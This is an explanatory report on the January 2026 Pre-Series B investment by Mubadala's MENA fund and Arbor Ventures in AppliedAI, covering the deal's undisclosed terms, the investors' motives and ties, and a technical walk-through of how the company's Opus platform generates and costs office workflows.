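# Mubadala and Arbor Ventures' investment in AppliedAI, January 2026

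## The January 2026 funding round and the company that raised it

AppliedAI is a software company from Abu Dhabi. Its product, Opus, is a platform on which large organisations design, run and supervise office processes, with AI models doing much of the work and people checking it. On 22 January 2026 the company announced that it had closed a Pre-Series B, a funding round that falls between a company's first large venture round and its second. Two investors led it. One was the MENA Venture Capital Fund (the letters stand for Middle East and North Africa) at Mubadala Investment Company, a sovereign investor, which means that a state owns it, here the emirate of Abu Dhabi. The other was Arbor Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests worldwide. In its statement, which Zawya published, AppliedAI gave one purpose for the money: selling Opus around the world, to customers in health care, insurance,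 banking, energy and government. (Opus has nothing to do with Claude Opus, a line of models from the AI company Anthropic.)

The statement does not disclose the amount raised, the valuation, the size of the stake or any board seats. Gulf News, in *Mubadala and Arbor back AppliedAI to scale its Opus platform*, noted that financial terms were missing, and Wamda, in *AppliedAI raises pre-Series B to scale enterprise AI platform*, described the round as "for an unknown value". Private companies often withhold such terms, but the amount and valuation of AppliedAI's previous round, eleven months earlier, were both public. The change could reflect a small round, a disappointing price or just the new investors' preference for discretion.

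Opus takes on work such as processing an insurance claim. The claim arrives as a bundle of documents. One person types the details into a system, another checks the policy, a third compares the bill with the medical record, and eventually someone approves a payment. A workflow is a fixed set of tasks like these, along with their order and the data that passes between them. Many insurers and hospitals pay an outside firm to do such routine work, an arrangement called business process outsourcing (BPO). Firstsource (2025), a Mumbai BPO company, described this work as teams manually reviewing information, verifying documents and coordinating approvals, with errors and delays. Opus gives many of the tasks to agents. An agent is a language model that chooses and carries out steps with tools, such as looking something up in a database or filling in a form, whereas a plain chatbot only answers a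 prompt. AppliedAI aims mostly at regulated industries, where the law governs how firms make, record and review their decisions. An insurer may have to show an auditor, months later, how it reached a particular decision, so it can't just hand its claims to an agent.

### What a Pre-Series B is

Young companies usually sell their shares in stages. A seed round pays for a first product, a Series A for turning the product into a business, and a Series B for making the business bigger. One example is 1001, an AI company with offices in the Gulf and London, which raised $9 million in a seed round in October 2025 and $30 million in a Series A the following June, according to Wamda's *1001 closes $30 million Series A to build sovereign AI in GCC* (2026). At each stage, the company and its investors agree on what the company is worth before the new money arrives (the pre-money valuation). That valuation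 and the amount invested determine how much of the company the investors get.

The letters in "Series A" and "Series B" are a custom that nobody enforces. The Saudi AI company Lucidya raised a $30 million Series B in July 2025, the largest such raise by any AI company in the kingdom, according to Bloomberg Government's *Aramco's VC Arm Backs Record AI Funding Round for Saudi Startup* (2025). Less than a year later, CNTXT AI, a company from the United Arab Emirates (UAE), raised twice as much in its Series A, as reported in Wamda's *CNTXT AI closes $60 million Series A to deploy secure AI infrastructure* (2026). Valuations don't follow the letters closely either. According to Intel Capital's *OPAQUE Raises $24M Series B at $300M Valuation to Advance Confidential AI*, the American company OPAQUE was valued at $300 million in its Series B, which was also the headline valuation of AppliedAI's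 Series A.

"Pre-Series B" is even vaguer. It typically means a smaller sum that a company raises after its Series A and before it is ready for, or wants, a full Series B. The label doesn't show whether the company is doing well, because a company might raise this money when an investor it likes turns up early, or when its cash is running down and its sales are not yet good enough to attract a Series B on decent terms.

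So we can't tell from the label whether AppliedAI's valuation rose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the new investors put in $20 million. If they valued AppliedAI at $600 million beforehand, they got 20/620 of it, or about 3.2%. If they valued it at $355 million, which would be a flat price (as the sums below show), they got 5.3%. If they valued it at $250 million, which would reduce the value of existing shareholders' stakes, they got 7.4%. AppliedAI could have published the same announcement in all three cases.

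The January funding may not have set a valuation. Companies often raise money between rounds with convertible instruments, where the investor pays now and receives shares later at a price that depends on the next full round. AppliedAI has not said whether it sold shares or a convertible instrument.

### The company before Opus

Arya Bolurfrushan founded AppliedAI in September 2021. He was born in New York, grew up in the UAE, studied at Carnegie Mellon, worked at Goldman Sachs and went to Harvard Business School. In EnterpriseAM's *AppliedAI's Arya Bolurfrushan takes us through how his company addresses AI "pilotitis"*, he said that around the time of the pandemic he was in Dubai, thinking of starting a fund to help companies use AI, but could not find the kind of business he wanted to back. He said he instead found services firms posing as product firms, and sellers of older automation software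 posing as AI companies.

The fund idea seems to have survived into the company's first years. The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council, in *The Applied AI Company*, described a firm with "a private equity mindset" that launched companies, invested in them and applied its own AI to them, and that would also buy up distressed AI assets. That is a rather different business from selling a software platform. The change came after 2023, when the company hired consultants from EY-Parthenon, the strategy arm of the accounting firm EY. By the account in EY's *How a strategic approach helped AppliedAI scale up*, the consultants helped narrow a wide range of industries and possible directions down to one plan, an AI product company that would start with insurance. (EY is describing its own client and its own good advice, so some allowance is in order.)

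Accounts differ on where AppliedAI was founded. Wamda and Middle East AI News, in *AppliedAI closes Pre-Series B funding round*, put the founding in the United States, while Abu Dhabi SME Hub's *AppliedAI Secures $55M Series A to Scale AI-Powered Claims Processing* puts it in the United Kingdom. An earlier Wamda article gives the United States in its summary and London a few lines later. The Applied AI Company (2022), as the firm then called itself, issued its $42 million funding announcement from Berlin and listed engineers in San Francisco, Berlin and the UAE. Some of these accounts probably refer to the place where Bolurfrushan registered the company, and others to the place where people were working. They agree that the company moved to Abu Dhabi in 2022.

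The company has gone by The Applied AI Company, AAICO and AppliedAI, and now goes by Opus on its website. It is separate from the appliedAI Initiative, a Munich organisation that helps German companies adopt AI and grew out of the entrepreneurship centre UnternehmerTUM. It is also separate from AI71, which was introduced as "Abu Dhabi's applied AI company" in the announcement of a CNTXT AI funding round in which it was one of the two lead investors.

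By early 2025 AppliedAI was processing medical billing records and insurance claims using AI and human reviewers, competing with ordinary outsourcing firms. Its automation product, Opus, became generally available on 14 October 2025, the date of SiliconANGLE's *AppliedAI's Opus makes compliant and reliable agentic automation available to every company* (2025), although one of the company's investors was already using the name in June. The Pre-Series B closed about a hundred days after Opus went on general sale. AppliedAI said then that it had more than 350 employees and that customers were using Opus in the United States, Europe and the Middle East. The same headcount appears in Firstsource's November 2025 release.

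### The last public price

AppliedAI's Series A is the best evidence of what the company might be worth. In February 2025 it announced that it had raised $55 million at a pre-investment valuation of $300 million, according to Wamda's *AppliedAI closes $55 million Series A, led by G42* (2025). G42 is an Abu Dhabi AI group. The article also names the American venture firm Bessemer Venture Partners, the software company Palantir, the consultancy McKinsey and the investment firm Accrete Capital. In June, the Dubai venture firm Middle East Venture Partners (MEVP) said its investment completed the $55 million. MEVP's statement, which Zawya also carried, lists the other investors as G42, Bessemer and the UAE telecoms group e&.

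AppliedAI's value just after the deal (the post-money valuation) was $355 million, which is the $300 million pre-money valuation plus the $55 million raised. The new investors' share was therefore 55/355, or about 15.5%, and the earlier shareholders together kept the other 84.5%. This assumes that the whole $55 million bought new shares at the stated valuation, which is the normal reading of such an announcement, though AppliedAI has not published a breakdown of its ownership.

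The $300 million valuation is somewhat less trustworthy than one set by outsiders, because G42, which led the round, had already invested in the company in 2022. An existing shareholder has conflicting incentives, since a lower price buys it more new shares but a higher one makes its old shares look more valuable. Accrete Capital has even closer ties to AppliedAI, as Bolurfrushan co-founded Accrete, according to Investopia's speaker biography, *Arya Bolurfrushan*. However, Bessemer was not among the investors the company named in 2022, and a large American venture firm has no obvious reason to overvalue an Abu Dhabi start-up. Mubadala already had an indirect interest in AppliedAI before its own fund invested in January 2026, because it was a backer of G42, according to Zawya's *Mubadala, Microsoft-backed G42 leads $55mln investment in AppliedAI*.

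According to EY's case study, AppliedAI raised $47 million about a year after the 2023 consulting work began, then closed another round a year later. No separate 2024 raise appears in the other accounts, so the $47 million is more likely an early count of the Series A, and the later round the Pre-Series B, though this is a guess. Based on the better-supported figures, AppliedAI had announced $97 million in funding before January 2026, with $42 million in 2022 and $55 million in the Series A.

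The outsourcing company Firstsource bought a stake in AppliedAI in November 2025 but did not say at the time how much it had paid. Because its shares trade in India, it has to publish detailed accounts. Firstsource's *Annual Report for FY 2025-26* lists 13,747 Series A shares of "Applied AI Corporation Limited" at a subscription price of $181.85 each, or about $2.5 million in total.

The price of $181.85 a share can't be converted into a valuation of the whole company because AppliedAI has not published its total number of shares. If investors paid the same price in February 2025, then a company worth $355 million had about 1.95 million shares, and Firstsource owns roughly 0.7% of it. The assumption is plausible because Firstsource's shares belong to the Series A class. If it holds, AppliedAI was still selling stock at the February price in the autumn, about two months before the Pre-Series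 B. That would be weak evidence against any dramatic rise in value over the intervening months, since a company may give a good price to a partner that is going to bring it customers. Firstsource carried the holding at 248 million rupees on 31 March 2026, but that figure combines exchange-rate movements with any change in the estimated worth of the shares, so it can't be used to judge the January price.

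AppliedAI's last public valuation is therefore from its Series A: $300 million before the money, or $355 million after it. This is not the price of the 2026 round. Mubadala's fund and Arbor Ventures may have paid more or less than the Series A investors did, because AppliedAI had since released its main product and signed up a partner in the outsourcing business, and the market for AI companies had also moved.

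### Since January 2026

AppliedAI's most visible step after the round was its expansion into Asia. On 15 April 2026 it announced offices in Singapore, Malaysia and Hong Kong, along with a new version of its platform, Opus 2.0. According to TechNode Global, the company said it chose these places because they have some of the region's most demanding rules for banks, public bodies and health care. AppliedAI is betting that strict rules will keep general-purpose agents out and leave room for a product built around those rules. In EnterpriseAM's *Abu Dhabi-based AppliedAI is expanding into Asia*, Bolurfrushan gave much the same reason, citing regulatory depth and a concentration of the right industries. The company has not said how many people work in the three offices or how much of the January money went into them.

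The headquarters may have moved as well. In a joint announcement with AppliedAI on 21 May 2026, McKinsey still described the company as headquartered in Abu Dhabi. By early December the company's press page, Opus' *Press*, listed its headquarters as Austin, Texas, and its staff as about 400. The page lists no announcement of a move, and "HQ" there may refer to the American business. If the company has left Abu Dhabi, that is a little awkward, because in January it was presenting itself as an emerging "national champion" for the emirate, whose government owns one of the two lead investors.

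The same page has no funding news later than January 2026, so the Series B that is supposed to follow a Pre-Series B had not been announced by then. It also gives no newer valuation or revenue figure. The missing revenue is arguably the bigger gap, because an outsider could use annual sales to compare AppliedAI with similar software companies and roughly estimate what the January investors might reasonably have paid. The company's staff of 400 is a poor substitute because headcount mostly reflects spending.

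## Who the investors are and what they said they were buying

### Mubadala and its regional venture fund

Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a member of Abu Dhabi's ruling family, chairs the board of state-owned Mubadala (Khan, 2026, *Mubadala's asset base grows 17% to $385bn on UAE portfolio boost*). Mubadala had $385 billion of assets at the end of 2025 and invested about $39 billion that year. It reported average annual returns of 10.7% over five years and 10.3% over ten, in results carried by Zawya. Those averages cover the whole portfolio, about 44% of which is in North America (Semafor, 2026, *Abu Dhabi's Mubadala soars after dealmaking spree*), so we can't tell from them how Mubadala's small investments in Gulf start-ups have performed.

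The MENA Venture Capital Fund is one of those small bets. It seems to go back to 2019, when Mubadala Capital, the group's asset-management arm, set aside $250 million for technology companies in the region. According to the launch statement, also on Zawya, $150 million would go into funds run by other venture firms and $100 million would buy shares in young companies directly. Mubadala Capital wanted the direct fund to hold 15 companies, whose founders had to commit to Hub71, Abu Dhabi's centre for start-ups. The first company it held was Bayzat, a Dubai firm whose software handles payroll and health insurance for small businesses.

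The evidence linking AppliedAI's new investor to the 2019 fund is mostly a shared name. Middle East AI News calls the investor "VentureMENA", and Superscout's directory entry *Venture MENA* describes a $100 million fund that dates from 2019 and is managed by Mubadala Capital. However, Ali Eid AlMheiri, who now speaks for the fund, works in Mubadala's UAE Investments platform, so the fund may have moved within the group. As well as buying shares in companies, it put money into a Middle East and Africa fund run by the Austrian venture firm Speedinvest in April 2026, according to Wamda's *Speedinvest launches MEA fund backed by Mubadala, QIA, and EIB Global* (2026). The $100 million figure could therefore be out of date.

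If the 2019 design still holds, the direct fund invests an average of about $6.7 million per company. In 2025, Mubadala as a whole invested that much every hour and a half on average.

The fund has also invested in Stake, a UAE company that lets people buy fractions of a property. It joined Stake's $31 million round in February 2026, according to Wamda's *Stake closes $31 million Series B led by Emirates NBD* (2026). Mubadala has made much larger investments in the region, though not all of them came from the MENA fund. Five days after the AppliedAI round, Wamda reported that Mubadala had led a $170 million investment in the property website Property Finder.

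### Arbor Ventures

Melissa Guzy and Wei Hopeman founded Arbor Ventures in 2012 (Armaza, *Melissa Guzy, Arbor Ventures Co-Founder*) or 2013 (Waveup's directory entry, *Arbor Ventures*). The firm is based in Singapore and has offices in Asia, the Middle East, Europe and the United States. It specialises in financial technology, in which it includes insurance, cybersecurity and regulatory compliance software.

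The directory Waveup lists Arbor with 85 investments and $519 million under management across eight funds, including a first fund of $125 million and a second of $235 million. Another directory, F4 Fund, gives only $193 million, less than the second fund alone. The lower figure may leave out money Arbor has already returned to its investors, but neither figure is reliable.

F4 Fund also lists Arbor's usual investment as $1 million to $10 million, and says the firm avoids business software with no use in financial services. Opus, which is business software, presumably qualifies because insurers and banks can use it. Arbor may therefore care less than Mubadala does about hospitals, energy companies and ministries.

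A rough guess from these figures is that the round was about $17 million, the sum of an average investment from Mubadala's direct fund and the top of Arbor's range. The guess could easily be wrong, because other investors may have joined and venture funds often put more than their average into a company they especially like. Still, to match the $55 million Series A, both firms would have had to invest more than they usually appear to.

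The visible tie between Arbor and Abu Dhabi's state money is Arbor's history of investing alongside Mubadala. Pipeseed, a third directory, lists five joint investments. These deals don't give either firm a share in the other, but they make Arbor a somewhat less independent judge of AppliedAI than an investor with no ties to Mubadala would be.

### The reasons they gave

Both investors gave their reasons in AppliedAI's own announcement, where investors would not be expected to raise doubts. AlMheiri said Mubadala was committed to "empowering local champions" able to lead internationally. He described Opus as secure, scalable and built for particular industries, and said the investment fitted an aim of developing regional technology leaders who could set standards in "responsible AI".

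Mubadala often uses the word "champion". Its chief executive, Khaldoon Khalifa Al Mubarak, said in the 2025 results that it had spent nearly a quarter of a century creating "sector-based champions". One is Mubadala Bio, a life sciences company with ten facilities. AppliedAI is much smaller, with a few hundred employees, so AlMheiri was talking about what it might become.

His statement on AppliedAI contained no financial claim that anyone could check, and didn't mention the company's revenue, growth or likely return. When he spoke about Stake the next month, he praised its "strong fundamentals" and disciplined execution. Press officers often draft such remarks, so the difference may not mean much.

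Khaled Lababidi, a partner at Arbor, gave a more commercial reason. He saw three trends meeting in AppliedAI: large organisations were adopting AI, regulation was complicated, and companies needed to change how they operated. AppliedAI later made much the same bet on strict rules in Asia. The bet pays off only if Opus is better at satisfying regulators and bigger competitors can't quickly add the same features.

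Lababidi also made the most useful claim in either statement, that AppliedAI had a "proven ability to deploy at scale with Fortune 500 clients" (the 500 largest US companies by revenue). Investors normally see contracts and talk to customers before investing, so he probably had better information than the public does. But he named no clients and didn't say how much work they had handed to Opus. A large company can count as a client even if it bought the software for only one small department.

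### What a state may want besides profit

A private venture fund like Arbor's invests other people's money, usually over about ten years, and tries to return it with a profit. Mubadala also aims for financial returns, but it describes a second purpose, which is to help diversify the UAE's economy. It reports that its UAE investments contributed 45 billion dirhams to GDP in 2025, equal to 5.7% of Abu Dhabi's non-oil GDP, and supported 98,000 jobs directly and indirectly. An engineer's salary in Abu Dhabi is a cost to both investors, but for Mubadala it also serves a government goal.

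Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stake in AppliedAI is worth $10 million to an investor who cares only about profit. If Mubadala values the local jobs, exports and prestige at another $2 million, it could sensibly pay $12 million for the same stake, and the price would then be a poor guide to expected profits. Arbor's participation is some reassurance, because it has no obvious reason to pay for Abu Dhabi's prestige, but only if both investors paid the same price. AppliedAI has not published the terms.

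The two aims can also conflict after the investment. If AppliedAI has moved its headquarters to Texas, as its press page suggests, Arbor might welcome the move closer to American insurers, but Mubadala would lose part of what AlMheiri said it was supporting. The 2019 fund dealt with this problem by requiring a commitment to Hub71. AppliedAI hasn't said whether it accepted any such condition.

There is a decent case for taking state money. Ashurst, a law firm, points out that sovereign funds have a lot of capital and invest for the long term. That suits a company selling to hospitals and banks, whose purchases can take a very long time. State funds can also keep investing when others stop. Venture funding in the Middle East and North Africa fell 22% in the first half of 2026, to $1.35 billion, and the number of deals fell 41%, to 214, according to Arab News' *Regional conflict drags MENA startup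 funding down 22%* (2026). Those figures imply that the average deal grew by about a third and that the money went to fewer companies. AppliedAI closed its round at the start of that period.

Research on government venture capital is more mixed. *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (James Brander, Qianqian Du and Thomas Hellmann, 2015) studied companies in 25 countries. Companies with both government-sponsored and private investors raised more money than those with only private investors, and much more than those with only government-sponsored investors. They were also more likely to go public or be sold, largely because they had raised more. Markets with more government venture money also had more funded companies, which counts against the worry that state funds merely push out private ones.

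A 2010 working version of the same paper is less encouraging for AppliedAI. In it, companies that got a moderate share of their money from government-sponsored funds did better than those with only private backing, but companies that got a large share did worse. The benefit appeared only with funds that governments supported but did not fully own, and Abu Dhabi's government fully owns Mubadala. In *Government, venture capital and the growth of European high-tech entrepreneurial firms* (2014), a study of young European technology firms, Luca Grilli and Samuele Murtinu found that joint investments by government and private funds raised sales growth only when the private investor led. A state fund and a private one jointly led the investment in AppliedAI, so that finding doesn't clearly apply.

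Political influence is a separate worry. Shai Bernstein, Josh Lerner and Antoinette Schoar (2013), in *The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds*, found that funds with politicians involved in their management were more likely to invest at home. Those funds also tended to buy into industries when prices were high relative to earnings, and the valuations then fell. Mubadala fits the pattern uncomfortably well, since its chairman is a senior royal and it was investing at home, in AI, at a time of great enthusiasm for AI. But a finding about averages can't settle whether AppliedAI was a bad buy, and the chairman may not have been involved in an investment this small.

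### The links between Mubadala, G42 and Healthpoint

Mubadala was connected to AppliedAI before the January round. It had backed G42, which led the Series A, and in 2019 it had committed money to Middle East Venture Partners, which also invested in the Series A. That money may have gone into a different fund from the one that holds AppliedAI.

Two of AppliedAI's investors, G42 and Mubadala, also have ties to Healthpoint, an Abu Dhabi hospital that supplied data AppliedAI used in testing Opus. One of the two investors backs the other, and in October 2022 they announced a merger of their health businesses, G42 Healthcare and Mubadala Health. The combined company, M42, includes Healthpoint among its hospitals, according to a later G42 statement.

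There is nothing improper about these links. Abu Dhabi is small and has a few very large investors, so a local company that wants hospital records will have trouble finding a hospital with no connection to any of them. The links may have made Mubadala a better-informed buyer, if its staff could ask people at M42 what they thought of Opus.

Shared ownership affects what an outsider should conclude from business within the group. Supplying data is not the same as buying software. If Healthpoint did become a paying customer, that would be fair evidence that Opus could pass a hospital's security checks and handle real patient records, but much weaker evidence that other hospitals wanted it. A shared owner can arrange the first meeting, and the hospital may tolerate faults that would lose AppliedAI the sale elsewhere. In the worst case, an investor funds a company and the investor's other businesses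 provide its revenue, which makes demand look stronger than it is.

Sales to hospitals and insurers that share no owner with AppliedAI would be better evidence, especially if those customers renewed at full price after a year or two. Lababidi's Fortune 500 clients might well meet that standard, but AppliedAI has not named them.

### Other Gulf AI deals of 2026

AppliedAI's round was small in a year of enormous Gulf spending on AI. MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investor to which Mubadala has committed capital, raised a fund of nearly $50 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*. Most of the companies and projects MGX backs, such as OpenAI and data centres, supply AI models or the computing power they need, while AppliedAI sells products built on such models.

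Mubadala's deal with Together AI, a San Francisco company that provides computing power and tools for running openly available AI models, is more similar to its AppliedAI investment. Mubadala invested in Together AI's Series C in July 2026, and in September the two agreed to look for AI infrastructure investments in the UAE. Together AI will open an office in Abu Dhabi. *阿布達比主權基金Mubadala攜手美國Together AI 搶攻人工智慧商機* (方, 2026) puts the whole round at $100 million, whereas *Mubadala and Together AI partner on UAE AI infrastructure push* (The Datatech Times, 2026) gives that figure for Mubadala's stake alone. Even if $100 million was the whole round, it was probably several times the size of AppliedAI's. AlMheiri, who also spoke for Mubadala on this deal, said it wanted to attract leading technology companies and deepen local skills. The deal brings foreign expertise into Abu Dhabi, whereas Mubadala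 hopes to send AppliedAI's local product abroad.

1001's $30 million Series A in June had a different balance of private and state money. Lux Capital, an American venture firm, led the round, and Sanabil Investments, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, took a smaller part. 1001 builds AI systems that help airports, ports and energy companies make operating decisions. Wamda published 1001's argument that Gulf countries should own and govern such systems rather than rely on foreign suppliers. That argument appeals to governments as both customers and investors, but it could be awkward for AppliedAI, which needs buyers in America, Europe and Asia to be comfortable with a supplier partly owned by Abu Dhabi.

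1001, Stake and Property Finder all published the size of their rounds. Mubadala's MENA fund took part in the Stake deal, so Mubadala evidently doesn't always insist on keeping the amount secret. The decision to withhold the amount in January more likely came from AppliedAI or Arbor, or from something particular to the deal.

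## How Opus generates a workflow from a description of the work

Mubadala's fund and Arbor Ventures were partly betting that bigger software companies would struggle to copy Opus. Its ability to design workflows looks hardest to copy. A customer describes some office work, and Opus proposes the tasks, their order and the points where a person should check the results. AppliedAI published a method for this in November 2024. The paper, *Opus* (Fagnoni, Mesbah and colleagues, 2024), explains how to turn a client's documents into a finished workflow, using medical coding as an example.

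The product on sale today may no longer follow this published design. In May 2026 the company announced that it had rebuilt every core component "from the ground up" (Opus, 2026). But it still calls the 2024 work its "foundational paper" on its research page, and it still advertises the design's two main parts, the Large Work Model and the Work Knowledge Graph, by name.

### The coder's job

Medical coding means turning a patient's records into the standard codes that hospitals use for billing. Healthpoint, the Abu Dhabi hospital with ties to two of AppliedAI's investors, helped the team map how coders handle outpatient visits. Each visit produces the doctor's consultation note, a list of the tests and drugs ordered, and sometimes reports such as X-ray or MRI results. The coder searches these documents for particular facts, picks out the medically significant problems and judges how risky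 the case is. Fixed rules then turn those three findings into one code for the visit.

The American Medical Association publishes guidelines for this work, but hospitals often adapt them, and the adaptations are hard to write down. Fagnoni and colleagues argue that for much outsourced office work, firms keep their procedures private, document them badly, or don't document them at all. A language model can't have learned a procedure that never appeared in its training data, so it will tend to write a workflow that looks sensible but misses the local steps.

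That argument still largely holds. Models have improved enormously since 2024, but they can't have been trained on a manual that a hospital keeps private. A current model can do much more with the manual once someone provides it, though, so the rest of AppliedAI's system may matter less than it did.

The design represents a workflow as a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a diagram of tasks joined by one-way arrows that never loop back. Each task is a list of instructions, and an instruction can be a call to an AI model, ordinary code or a review by a human expert. An agent is one kind of instruction here, whereas many other systems make every task an agent. This suits medical coding well, because a model can read the doctor's note and ordinary code can then apply the fixed rules. The same findings therefore always give the same billing code, and an auditor can see why.

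### Working out what the client wants

The system starts with the Workflow Intention, the matched set of input, process and output that states what a workflow is for. The client has to supply a sample input and at least one other thing. This can be an example of the output it wants, or documents that explain the process, such as the manuals that outsourcing firms use to train their staff. In the coding example, the input is the record of a visit with the patient's details removed, the output is the right billing code, and the process documents are the coding guidelines. (The current product asks for less. According to Opus' *Generate a Workflow*, a page for software developers, a plain-language request is enough, and the customer can attach up to ten files.)

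Neural networks then convert each kind of material, whether text, images, audio or video, into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Material with similar meanings gets similar numbers. If the doctor's note is a scan, the system extracts the words and encodes the page's layout. Another network merges all of this into a single vector for the whole intention.

That network also has to fill in whatever the client left out. It does this with attention, the mechanism language models use to calculate how relevant the parts of their input are to one another. The sample input acts as a query, which the network matches against the other material the client provided. The network should be able to infer what the output looks like from a visit record and the guidelines, or the process from a visit record and the finished code. When the client supplies everything, the desired output takes priority.

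Inferring the process from examples is much harder than inferring the output from a description of the process. An attentive reader can normally find the required output in a coding manual. But many procedures would produce the same code from one patient's record, including some that would give the next patient the wrong code. A client who sends only before-and-after examples is therefore relying heavily on the later steps.

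Finally, a decoder network writes the intention out as ordinary text, describing the input, the output and the process between them. This text later goes to the Large Work Model. The vector is used separately to search AppliedAI's records of past work.

### Searching the Work Knowledge Graph

The Work Knowledge Graph is a private database of tasks that AppliedAI collected from workflows in many industries and from the use of Opus. Each task has a title, a description, an industry and text about how past workflows carried it out. An arrow joins two tasks if a past workflow ran one directly after the other.

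To find relevant tasks, the system measures the cosine similarity between the intention's vector and the vector for each task's text. This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, if each vector had only two numbers and the intention were (3, 4), a task at (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, and a task at (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0. The system keeps every task above a threshold, so a threshold of 0.8 would keep the first task and drop the second. In the coding example, it would ideally keep "identify prescriptions in a consultation note" and drop "check a passport photo".

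One weakness is that the system scores each task by comparing it with the intention of the whole job. "Convert scanned pages to text" could score poorly because it isn't specific to medicine, even if it is essential to coding a visit, and a useless task could score well because it mentions billing codes.

The arrows in the graph also carry weights, which show how well established a connection is:

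weight = 1 − exp(−λn)

Here n counts how often past workflows ran the two tasks in succession, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the weight grows. With λ = 0.1, a pair that has occurred once gets a weight of 0.10, a pair that has occurred 10 times gets 0.63, and one that has occurred 50 times gets 0.99. After that, more repetitions make almost no difference. (Strictly, the definition counts different coded versions of the pair, so running one unchanged program a thousand times would still count as one.)

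The weight measures how commonly one task follows another. If 50 hospitals assign the billing code straight after rating the risk, without anyone checking the rating, the arrow between those two tasks gets a weight of 0.99, whether skipping the check is safe or a common mistake. AppliedAI also stores the costs and success rates of past work, and success rates would be the natural way to tell good habits from bad ones.

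### Prompting the Large Work Model

The search leaves a set of matching tasks, possibly from quite different kinds of work. The system splits them into clusters of similar tasks. For each cluster it then finds the smallest tree of arrows in the Work Knowledge Graph that connects all the tasks. The tree can pass through tasks that the search missed, so "convert scanned pages to text" may come back in at this point if past workflows usually ran it just before reading a note. ("Smallest" presumably means the fewest arrows. A tree that minimised the weights would favour the connections that past workflows used least.)

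The system walks through the tree, following each branch to its end before starting the next, and turns the tasks into text. It puts this text and the written intention into a prompt and sends it to the Large Work Model. The model returns an ordered list of tasks, each with a title, a description and instructions. The system does this once per cluster, which produces several candidate workflows for the same job.

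Retrieval-augmented generation is a standard technique that looks up relevant material and adds it to a prompt. Many office chatbots use it to answer questions about company documents. AppliedAI's version retrieves descriptions of how people did similar work, along with the order of the steps.

According to its designers, the "Large Work Model" is a language model that AppliedAI fine-tuned, meaning that the company trained an existing model further on examples of the task it wanted. The name suggests a new kind of AI, though, and Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi-based AppliedAI announces world’s first 'Large Work Model'* called it "first-of-its-kind". The model came in two sizes, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Meta's openly available Llama 3 models came in the same sizes, so AppliedAI may well have started from those, but it didn't name the underlying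 model.

If AppliedAI has an advantage that competitors can't easily copy, it is probably the graph. Assuming the graph contains a large collection of other organisations' procedures, it is much rarer than the ability to fine-tune a language model.

Some of the tasks in the model's reply come from the retrieved text, and others from what it learned in training. The model has to be able to add tasks from its training because the graph may not contain every step that a particular client requires, but this also allows it to add a plausible step that no medical coder has ever performed.

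### Joining the candidate workflows

Suppose the model has written two workflows for coding a visit. In the careful one, Opus reads the documents, makes separate model calls for the facts, the problems and the risk, has a human coder review the findings, and applies the rules. In the quick one, it reads the documents, gets all three findings from a single model call, and applies the rules without human review.

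The system first works out how the tasks in each candidate list depend on one another and turns the list into a small directed acyclic graph (DAG). It then merges the DAGs into one Workflow Graph, using the Work Knowledge Graph as a guide. If a task from one candidate came directly before a task from another in past work, the system adds an arrow between them.

In the example, both candidates end by applying the rules. If any past workflow applied the rules straight after separate model calls, the system adds an arrow from the careful workflow's model calls to the quick workflow's last task. The merged graph then has a third path that neither candidate contained, with separate model calls and no human review. The merging step can therefore combine the best parts of several workflows, or remove a check that the Large Work Model had included.

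Sometimes the candidates have nothing in common and the merged graph falls into separate pieces. AppliedAI also trained a graph attention network to suggest extra tasks from the Work Knowledge Graph that would connect them. At first the extra tasks have to match the existing ones perfectly, with a similarity of 1. The system then gradually lowers the requirement until everything connects. The published algorithm sets no minimum, so it would keep accepting worse matches as long as the pieces stayed apart.

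The merged graph should have no loops, but the published algorithm doesn't check for them. A loop could form if one past workflow assessed the problems before the risk and another assessed the risk before the problems. This probably does little harm, since going round a loop only adds cost and the last step looks for the lowest-cost path.

### Choosing the cheapest path

Every path through the merged graph, from the client's input to the output, is a possible workflow. The system chooses between them by cost:

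cost of a path = α × compute + β × time + γ × model fees

Compute is the processing power the tasks use, and model fees are the charges for using particular AI models. The weights α, β and γ set how much each of the three matters. The cost of a path is the sum of the costs of its tasks.

The numbers for the coding example are invented. Compute and model fees are counted in cents, with weights of 1, and each minute of time counts as 4 cents. Reading the documents costs 6 cents, the single model call 13, the separate model calls 29, the coder's review 24, and applying the rules 1.

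| Path | Compute (cents) | Time (minutes) | Model fees (cents) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model call | 4 | 2 | 8 | 20 |
| Separate model calls | 6 | 3 | 18 | 36 |
| Separate model calls and a coder's review | 6 | 9 | 18 | 60 |

The system finds the lowest-cost path with Dijkstra's algorithm, a method for finding the shortest route through a network. The standard algorithm adds up the costs of the connections, such as the lengths of roads. AppliedAI modified it to add up the costs of the tasks instead, like tolls a driver pays in each town.

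The algorithm always extends the lowest-cost route it has found so far. It starts by reading the documents, at a cost of 6. From there, the single model call would bring the total to 19, and the separate calls would bring it to 35. It chooses the single call, applies the rules and reaches the output with a total of 20. Any other route would cost more than 35, so it stops without calculating the cost of the coder's review.

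The formula has no term for errors, so the cheapest path may not be the most reliable. If the three paths give the wrong billing code in 15%, 10% and 3% of cases, and each wrong code costs $5 to correct, errors add an average of 75, 50 and 15 cents per case. The totals become 95, 86 and 75 cents, and the path with human review goes from the most expensive to the cheapest.

The published formula penalizes a path for the time a human review takes but gives no credit for the mistakes the review catches. If two paths differ only in that one skips the review, the system will always choose the one that skips it. This is an odd property in a product for regulated industries. AppliedAI could avoid the problem by removing every path that lacks a required review before the system picks the best-scoring one, but it would have to add that rule outside the formula.

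Fagnoni and colleagues write that optimisation should respect limits on time, accuracy and cost, and that it draws on the graph's arrow weights and the success rates of past work. But none of these appears in the formula, which they present as a simple version of a cost model they chose not to describe in full. A year later, *Opus* (Seroul, Fagnoni and colleagues, 2025) added the chance of a correct output.

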